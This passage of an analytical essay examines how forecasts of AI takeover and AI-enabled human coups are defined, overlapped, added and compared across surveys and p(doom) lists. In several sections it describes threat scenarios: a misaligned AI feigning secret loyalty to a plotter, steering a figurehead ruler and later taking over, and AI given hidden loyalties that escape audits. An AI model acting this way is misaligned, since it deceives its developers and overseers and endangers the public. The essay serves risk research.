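The total risk of takeover is 28%. Adding 10% and 20% gives 30%, but that counts two futures in every 100 twice, because in those a human takeover replaced an AI takeover. The other eight human takeovers happened in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover.

If an AI takeover counts as a loss of 1 and a human takeover as a loss of 0.1, the ten human takeovers add 1 to the total loss and prevent 2, so it falls from 20 to 19. On these assumptions, human takeovers reduce the total loss whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%. The commenter gave the same threshold and thought that most people who had considered AI risk at length would put the chance of AI takeover above it.

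Lukas Finnveden, the report's other author, agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. A successful coup would also be evidence about alignment, because the plotter has to trust AI systems that could keep the power for themselves. If the systems hand it over, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Human takeovers would therefore come mostly from futures that would otherwise have had no takeover.

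Taken to its limit, this argument gives a different tree:

- **20 futures:** AI systems are misaligned and take over, whether or not anyone attempts a coup.
- **80 futures:** AI systems are aligned.
  - **10 futures:** people use them to take over.
  - **70 futures:** nobody takes over.

The total risk is now 30%, because no human takeover replaces an AI takeover, and the total loss rises from 20 to 21. Finnveden claimed only that human takeovers come disproportionately from the safer futures, so a realistic version would fall between the two trees. The result depends on the share of human takeovers that replace an AI takeover, which is 20% in the commenter's tree and zero in Finnveden's. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, human takeovers reduce the total loss only when that share is above 10%.

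The dispute therefore changes the total probability of takeover by only two points, but it can reverse the conclusion about whether human takeovers make the future better or worse. Finnveden added that people who accept the one-tenth figure should check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. Some measures, such as government-mandated audits for hidden aims, would reduce both risks.

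Another participant doubted that a coup would make AI takeover much less likely, because the international race could continue and misaligned systems might keep using the ruler until they no longer needed one. The participant added that a world that had let a coup in the United States become possible had probably also neglected basic precautions against misaligned AI. Finnveden replied that systems capable of taking over a country could probably also end the international race, unless the race was very close.

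Hadshar's profile also describes effects in both directions. A developer without competitors has less reason to cut corners on safety, but competing to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. People who fear their AI is misaligned may be less willing to attempt a coup with it. Hadshar concludes that the net effect on other AI risks is unclear.

### Who is in charge behind a figurehead?

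The argument becomes harder to settle when the human ruler isn't really in control, as in case 4. In the version Davidson described to Wiblin, a misaligned system pretends to be secretly loyal to a plotter, helps the plotter seize power, uses its influence over the new ruler to get itself deployed in the army, and later takes over. Davidson compared this to the Spanish conquistadors, who helped local groups gain power until the Spanish were strong enough to push those groups aside.

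Davidson finds it very plausible that a misaligned AI system could encourage someone who already wanted power. But he expects most people who attempt a coup to have ordinary human motives and to need little persuasion from AI.

The commenter's tree can include figureheads if some of the ten coups only appear to succeed:

- **10 futures:** people seem to take over.
  - **6 futures:** the ruler keeps control.
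  - **4 futures:** AI systems end up in control.
- **90 futures:** no coup happens.
  - **18 futures:** AI systems take over.
  - **72 futures:** nobody takes over.

An estimator who classifies takeovers by who seized power first would report a 10% chance of human takeover and an 18% chance of AI takeover. Classifying them by who ends up in control would change those figures to 6% and 22%, leaving the total at 28%.

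Finnveden thought his argument depended on how figureheads are classified. If they count as AI takeovers, the AI systems in every remaining human takeover really did hand over power, and the risk of a later AI takeover is low. If they count as human takeovers, an AI takeover is fairly likely to follow, as it does in four of the ten cases here. He pointed out that, in practice, human takeovers reduce the risk of AI takeover by the same amount under either classification. In this tree they don't reduce it at all, because AI systems end up in control in 22 futures instead of 20.

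The choice does matter when somebody assigns a severity to each category. If the four futures with figureheads count as human takeovers, with a loss of 0.1 each, the total loss is 19, which makes coups look helpful. The total rises to 22.6 if those futures are each given a loss of 1 because AI systems end up controlling them.

| Tree | Human takeover | AI takeover | Total risk | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
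| No human takeovers | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Human takeovers pre-empt AI takeovers | 10% | 18% | 28% | 19 |
| Human takeovers come only from safe futures | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21 |
| Four figureheads, counted as human takeovers | 10% | 18% | 28% | 19 |
| Four figureheads, counted as AI takeovers | 6% | 22% | 28% | 22.6 |

### Where do hidden loyalties go?

An AI with a hidden loyalty is aligned with whoever it secretly serves, but misaligned with the people who think they control it. Unlike in the figurehead case, people could know all the facts, including who ends up in power, and still disagree about whether the AI was misaligned.

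Ryan Greenblatt's definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, resolves most of this. Greenblatt counts a takeover only if the AI systems go egregiously against their developer's intentions and "aren't controlled by some other human group". Suppose a foreign spy secretly makes a company's AI loyal to a foreign government, and the AI then carries out a coup for that government. The coup isn't an AI takeover because a human group controls the AI, even though the AI defies its developer. A coup by the company's own executives doesn't count either. Anyone using this definition would have to count both coups as human takeovers or leave them out.

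But an estimator who starts from how a takeover unfolds could easily count AI-enabled human takeovers along with AI takeovers. Davidson told Docker that the story is much the same whether an AI's hidden aim arose by accident in training or a chief executive put it there. Someone estimating how likely AI systems are to hide an agenda from auditors and then seize power would naturally include both cases.

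The same estimates can make either AI takeover or human takeover look more likely, depending on how takeovers through hidden loyalties are classified. Suppose an estimator gives 6% to takeovers by AI systems that serve nobody, 3% to takeovers through hidden loyalties and 4% to takeovers by openly obedient AI. If a takeover counts as an AI takeover whenever the systems betrayed their official users, AI takeover gets 9% and human takeover 4%. If it counts as one only when no human controls the systems, AI takeover gets 6% and human takeover 7%.

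Treating hidden loyalties as misalignment can also lead to mistakes about how competition between AI companies affects the risk. Davidson argues that if one company's training method produces misaligned AI, other companies' methods probably do too, so misaligned systems from ten companies might collude. If one chief executive has given an AI a secret loyalty, that is much weaker evidence that the other nine have done the same. Having many competing companies should therefore reduce the risk from hidden loyalties more than the risk from accidental misalignment, and a combined figure would hide that difference.

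Davidson also told Wiblin that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming, because a skilled team could work to install and hide them, while scheming would have to arise without anyone intending it. Secret loyalties aren't necessarily more likely overall, since someone still has to decide to plant one. Their purpose also may not be a coup. Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company could use a secret loyalty to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. Audits that removed the loyalty would make a company coup less likely but could make a government coup easier.

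### When is a human takeover an existential catastrophe?

An estimate of existential risk should include a human takeover only if it destroys most of humanity's potential, so whether a takeover counts depends on how bad it would be and how long it would last. Davidson's 10% estimate includes takeovers that are not worldwide or cause no permanent loss. Hadshar thinks a group that seized the United States or China could then dominate the world if that country also led in AI, but a coup in a weaker country might have little effect beyond its borders.

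Opinions also differ about worldwide takeovers. Hadshar agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that rule by a few humans might be about as bad as rule by AI systems that keep humans alive. Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* compares the humans and AI systems that would actually seize power, rather than typical ones. On either view, an existential-risk figure that includes an AI takeover should also include the equivalent permanent world dictatorship by humans. Hadshar generally doubts that any regime would last forever, including one run by AI systems that leave humans alive.

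Whether the one-tenth figure excludes human takeover from existential risk depends on how the loss varies between dictators. The commenter took the figure to mean losing 10% of the future's value. If every dictator destroyed exactly a tenth of that value, human takeover would add nothing to existential risk, because an existential catastrophe means losing most of it. If one dictator in ten ruined the future completely and the other nine did no lasting damage, the average loss would still be 10%, but a 10% chance of worldwide human takeover would add one percentage point to existential risk.

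## What happens when figures from different sources are added or compared?

People often quote AI risk figures side by side, and sometimes add them up. The table shows which of the five test cases each main figure includes, assuming that every takeover spreads worldwide and lasts, and that the survivors in case 5 never recover. Where a source counts deaths, the cell shows whether a typical takeover of that kind would qualify.

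| Figure | 1. AI systems seize power | 2. Head of state ends elections | 3. Executives hide loyalties | 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | 5. Weapon kills most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, "future AI advances" | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Counted | Counted |
| Grace and colleagues, "human inability to control" AI | Counted | Left out | Unclear | Counted | Left out |
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, any AI catastrophe | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
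| Bensinger, AI that doesn't do what its deployers wanted | Counted | Left out | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| Saeri and colleagues, misalignment | Counted | Unclear | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| Saeri and colleagues, power centralization | Left out | Counted | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| 2022 tournament and LEAP, more than 10% of humanity dies | Unclear | Left out | Left out | Unclear | Counted |
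| Rosenberg and colleagues, existential catastrophe | Unclear | Left out | Left out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Carlsmith, about 5% | Counted | Left out | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| Ord, 1 in 10 | Counted | Unclear | Unclear | Counted | Left out |
| Christiano, 22% | Counted | Left out | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| Christiano, 46% | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Davidson, 10% | Left out | Counted | Counted | Unclear | Left out |

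Only Davidson's 10% is nearly limited to human takeover, and it covers a single country. The power centralization figure includes human takeovers, but also companies that merely become very rich.

### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at m = 10%, a human takeover at h = 6% and a mixed takeover at b = 3%. These numbers are illustrative. Each possible future gets at most one label, so a human takeover that pre-empts a misaligned one counts only under h. The chance of any takeover is therefore m + h + b = 19%. Depending on how a source counts, the same forecaster could give any of four figures:

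| How the source counts | Formula | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover only | m | 10% |
| Misalignment, absorbing mixed takeover | m + b | 13% |
| Misalignment, absorbing mixed and human takeover | m + b + h | 19% |
| Sum of misalignment, misuse and power-concentration figures | m + 2h + 3b | 31% |

In the last row, the misalignment figure is 13% because it includes mixed takeovers. The misuse and power-concentration figures are 9% each because both include human and mixed takeovers. Adding the three counts every human takeover twice and every mixed takeover three times, so the sum is 12 points too high. Real misuse figures also include engineered plagues, which would make the sum even higher.

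A reader who saw 10% in one source and 19% in another might wrongly conclude that the second forecaster was almost twice as worried. Subtracting 10% from 19% wouldn't isolate human takeover, because the resulting 9% is h + b, which is 50% higher than the forecaster's real figure of 6%. Matching totals can also mislead, since someone who put 19% on misaligned takeover and nothing on the other two would match the third row exactly while disagreeing about every kind of takeover.

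A source that counts only takeovers that kill more than 10% of humanity reports m·dₘ + h·dₕ + b·d_b, where dₘ, dₕ and d_b are the shares of each kind of takeover that meet that threshold. The shares below are also illustrative.

| Kind of takeover | Probability | Share that passes the threshold | What the source counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 10% | 1 in 2 | 5% |
| Human | 6% | 1 in 20 | 0.3% |
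| Mixed | 3% | 1 in 3 | 1% |
| Total | 19% | | 6.3% |

Human takeover makes up almost a third of the forecaster's total but only about a twentieth of what the source counts. If the forecaster raised their estimate of human takeover, h, from 6% to 20%, the reported figure would rise only from 6.3% to 7%, and anyone tracking it from year to year would hardly notice the change.

### What overlapping figures say about a total

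Overlapping figures don't reveal the total, but they do limit it. If a set of categories has probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and every relevant event fits at least one of them, then

largest p ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 100% if the sum is higher.

The total equals the largest figure when that category contains all the others, and equals the sum when no two categories overlap. The forecaster's figures of 13%, 9% and 9% could therefore total anywhere from 13% to 31%, and the true total is 19%. Treating the three categories as independent gives about 28%, which is still too high because a single mixed takeover belongs to all three.

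The limits are much less informative for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Those 18 alone add up to at least 180%, and the largest single figure is 21.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5% and 100%. If the risks were independent, it would be 85% or more. The researchers warn against reading their results this way, because they didn't ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. In their more hopeful scenario, with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stay at 5% or more and several are much higher, so the sum is still above 150% and the limits are 12% and 100%.

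Even the lower limit of 21.5% is uncertain, because it is the average for dangerous capabilities among only the 120 experts who claimed expertise in that risk. If the other 152 would have given lower answers, the whole panel's average for any catastrophe could be below 21.5%.

Someone interested in takeovers might combine two of the categories, power centralization at 18% and misalignment at about 17%. The chance of catastrophic harm from at least one of them is between 18% and about 35%. But that harm could be a $100 billion loss without a takeover, so the chance of a takeover could be well below 18%.

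A direct question about the total avoids this problem. The 2022 tournament asked one, and Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median answers. Their median chance that any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 9.05%. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters other than disease add up to about 8%. For extinction, the median for any cause was 1%, while the medians for the separate causes add up to 0.47%. The forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but the medians for separate causes don't generally add up to the median for the total, and the figures for pathogens came from a separate survey after the tournament. The sum of the separate risks is an upper limit on the total only if the list of causes is complete.

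### One million deaths and 800 million

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of the tournament, where experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. They call the comparison difficult and note that their definition was more lenient, requiring about 1 million deaths instead of the tournament's 800 million.

The difference in death thresholds could explain the whole gap. The experts' 0.35% is about one-sixtieth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Its death threshold is 800 times higher, which is nearly three tenfold steps, so the probability would have to fall to about a quarter at each step. To reach the superforecasters' 0.01%, it would have to fall to about a fourteenth at each step. The tournament's own forecasts for 2030 fall even faster from catastrophe to extinction, which is roughly one more tenfold step. The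 experts' probability falls to about a seventeenth and the superforecasters' to about a hundredth.

That last step may be unusually steep. Some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, but that hardly matters for reaching 10 million deaths. The Delphi figure should be higher because it can include financial losses and authoritarian lock-in, but lower because it covers only one category of AI risk and the tournament covered all of them. The Delphi experts also answered three years later than the tournament forecasters. Human takeover could account for part of the gap, since the Delphi scale includes it and the tournament mostly doesn't, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

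Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a figure of 20% is consistent with anything from 2% to 100%. The platform question they cite asks whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs, and its threshold for losses is twice as high.

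Hadshar puts the tournament's forecasts in a table with estimates from other sources. The row for events that kill more than 10% of humanity includes Carlsmith's 14%, which is the product of the probabilities he gives his first four premises. Those premises require AI systems to seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage, but they don't require any deaths. The row for extinction includes Ord's 10%, which also covers futures in which billions of people survive. The footnotes explain these differences, but anyone who copies only the table will leave out the explanations.

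Comparing ratios instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree that extinction risk from AI is roughly ten times the risk from nuclear weapons. But in the table, Ord's 10% for AI is 100 times his 0.1% for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about five times their 0.074%. Part of the difference may come from Ord's broader definition, which probably raises his AI estimate more than his nuclear estimate because AI could ruin the future without killing everyone in more ways than nuclear war could.

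### Lists of p(doom)

Public lists of p(doom) put everyone's number in a single column. One widely read online list includes about 40 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at up to 99.999999%. The notes and sources behind the numbers show that many of these people were answering different questions.

| Person | Figure | What it is the probability of |
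|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade of 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Doom, if somebody creates artificial superintelligence |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Humans dooming themselves with AI as one of the causes |
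| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophe in which AI, or people using it, turn against humanity |

Christiano and Irving are both listed at 50%. Christiano's figure, rounded from 46%, includes permanent dictatorships and applies once powerful AI exists. Irving's figure assumes superintelligence, and the note doesn't define "doom". Christiano's figure for AI takeover alone is less than half as high, so using it would move him far down a ranking even though his views hadn't changed.

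Bengio's figure explicitly includes people who turn AI against humanity, so it should cover case 5 and perhaps cases 2 and 3. Karnofsky's range covers only AI takeover. He said he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%, so the range isn't really an estimate.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. A 2023 blog post gave Aaronson's estimate as 2%, and the list now gives it as 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom". He may have become more worried, or he may have been answering a broader question. The list's dates don't always show when an estimate was made. The list dates Shane Legg's 5–50% to May 2025, but that is when somebody looked up the source, an interview published in May 2011.

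### Multiplying a share by a total

There is no direct estimate of human takeover, and an estimate made by multiplying figures from two surveys depends heavily on which figures are used. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports conditional shares, and Grace and colleagues report overall probabilities. The average share for misuse was roughly 16%, and the average probability that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, which gives 2.6%. Using the medians, about 11% and 5%, gives 0.6%. Adding the average shares for war and "other", in case respondents put dictators there, raises the share to about 57% and the estimate to about 9.2%.

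This range is wide, but a worse problem is that the shares and the total describe different events. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defines an AI catastrophe in a way that includes a comfortable world dictatorship, which "disempowerment of the human species" may not cover. Multiplying the two figures could therefore apply a share that includes such dictatorships to a total that excludes them. Using the total from the question about "human inability to control" AI would be worse, because it mostly excludes misuse.

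The respondents were also different. One group was 75 safety and governance researchers and the other was more than a thousand people who had written machine-learning papers, and the two groups may worry about different things.

Multiplying averages can go wrong even within a single survey. Suppose one respondent puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and the share for misuse at 10%, and another puts the risk at 2% and the share at 60%. Their real estimates of catastrophic misuse are 5% and 1.2%, an average of 3.1%. But the average risk is 26% and the average share is 35%, which multiply to 9.1%, almost three times too high. The general rule is

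average of (risk × share) = average risk × average share + covariance,

where the covariance is negative if people who see more risk tend to give misuse a smaller share. That pattern seems likely here, because people who are very worried about AI are often worried about misalignment. The calculation needs each person's answers to both questions, and no one gave both.

Summaries can introduce simpler mistakes, such as reporting a probability as a share of respondents. The median expert in the 2016 survey gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% probability. Astral Codex Ten, comparing the 2020 survey with earlier ones, reports that 5% of the 2016 experts "predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome".

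### How much of the gap is about definitions?

Some studies asked the same people about different events, and others asked different people about the same event. Comparing the two kinds of study gives a rough idea of how much definitions affect the figures.

| What differs | Comparison | Figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Christiano: ruined future or AI takeover | 46%, 22% | 2 |
| Definition | Tournament experts: AI catastrophe or extinction by 2100 | 12%, 3% | 4 |
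| Definition | Superforecasters: AI catastrophe or extinction by 2100 | 2.13%, 0.38% | 6 |
| Definition | Concerned group: any of several bad outcomes or existential catastrophe by 2100 | 35%, 20% | 2 |
| Definition | Skeptics: any of several bad outcomes or existential catastrophe by 2100 | 7.6%, 0.12% | 63 |
| People | AI extinction by 2100: tournament experts or superforecasters | 3%, 0.38% | 8 |
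| People | Existential catastrophe by 2100: concerned group or skeptics | 20%, 0.12% | 167 |
| People | Any of several bad outcomes by 2100: concerned group or skeptics | 35%, 7.6% | 5 |

For most of these people, the definition changes the figure by a factor of two to six. The skeptics are the exception, because they consider lesser disasters much more likely than extinction or collapse. Human takeover is only one of many such lesser disasters, so it can explain only part of the difference.

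A large disagreement remains however the question is worded and whichever category a dictator's takeover is counted in. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The answer to one of the best short-term questions they found, due in 2030, is expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points out of nearly 23.

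Assumptions about timing can also affect the gap between two groups' forecasts. Among people who answered a survey after the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 had been about nine times the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports that when both groups assumed human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their forecasts were 6% and 1%, a ratio of six.

Sometimes estimates differ in the opposite direction from what their definitions would suggest. Bensinger's question was narrower than the 2020 survey's, but it drew higher answers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the forum post about Bensinger's survey, compared it with several other surveys and was still confused. The commenter suspected that the survey had attracted people with high estimates or encouraged high answers. Bensinger had suggested that some respondents might have been influenced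 by the forum discussion, or by knowing that he considered the risk high.

### Is misfiling a minor problem?

Errors from adding or comparing these figures arguably don't matter much. Christiano gives his own numbers half a significant figure, and Carlsmith's range runs from about 1% to 40%, so an error of a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty. The error is smaller still if human takeover is much less likely than misaligned takeover. For example, if their probabilities are 0.5% and 10%, counting human takeover as misaligned takeover only raises the figure from 10% to 10.5%.

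Many decisions also don't depend on the exact number. One of the skeptics told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but both groups gave it the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among catastrophic risks.

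This argument is convincing for someone deciding whether AI deserves attention at all, but much less so for someone deciding what to do about it. Training AI to obey its operators could reduce the risk of misaligned takeover and do nothing to stop a president from seizing power with an obedient AI army. The tournament's question treated AI as one item, so its answers don't help with that decision. Counting human takeover as misalignment may change the total only slightly, but it leaves no separate estimate of human takeover.

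The problem remains even though individual answers are uncertain. Random errors tend to cancel when a survey averages a thousand respondents, but a definition that leaves out dictators affects every answer in the same way. A larger survey therefore only gives a more precise figure for the wrong event.

### Questions that would keep takeovers apart

Chin lists existing frameworks that divide AI risk in incompatible ways. One separates decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones, while another groups accidents with misuse and separates both from misaligned goals. No arithmetic can convert figures from one framework into figures for the other, so each category needs its own question.

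The survey of long-term outcomes by Rosenberg and colleagues is a useful model because its options were mutually exclusive and it asked about misuse separately. However, it had no option for a takeover that leaves most people alive and reasonably content. Two yes-or-no questions would fill that gap. The first is whether somebody deliberately used AI to seize or entrench power, and the second is whether any human can still stop the AI systems afterwards.

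| | A human can still stop the AI systems | No human can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used AI to seize or entrench power | Human takeover (cases 2 and 3) | Mixed takeover (case 4) |
| Nobody did | Unplanned rule by a few people | Misaligned takeover (case 1) |

Every takeover belongs in exactly one of the four boxes. Case 3 counts as a human takeover because the executives can stop the systems, even though the government can't. The bottom-left box is for events like the one in which a president automates the civil service and gains total control without planning to. Most existing surveys have no obvious place for such events.

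A full set of questions could then be quite short:

1. What is the probability that, by 2050, a few people or a group of AI systems will use AI to gain illegitimate control of a major state and keep it for at least 20 years?
2. If that happens, how likely is each of the four boxes? The answers must add up to 100%.
3. For each box, how likely is it that the takeover spreads to most of the world?
4. For each box, how likely is it that more than 10% of humanity dies?
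5. Leaving takeovers aside, what is the probability that people deliberately use AI to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050?

The first question has no death threshold, so case 2 counts even if nobody dies. The fourth makes the answers comparable with tournament forecasts, and the fifth counts case 5 separately. Multiplying a share by a total is safe here because the same person gives both answers about the same event. The organisers should multiply for each respondent before averaging, and should report means, because the medians of the parts may not sum to the median of the total. They could also ask a random half of respondents about the four boxes first, to see how much the list changes the total.

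Survey length is one obstacle to using narrower categories. Saeri and colleagues kept theirs broad because dividing them further would have overburdened experts who already had 24 risks to rate. But they also suggest examining the highest-priority risks in more detail, and a survey about takeovers alone would have room for that detail.

Scoring the answers would be harder because cases 2 and 4 can look the same from outside, so a panel of judges in 2050 might not know which to choose. For the first question, the judges would only have to decide whether the takeover happened and forecast whether it will last. A tournament could score that question and treat the division into cases as a survey of opinion.
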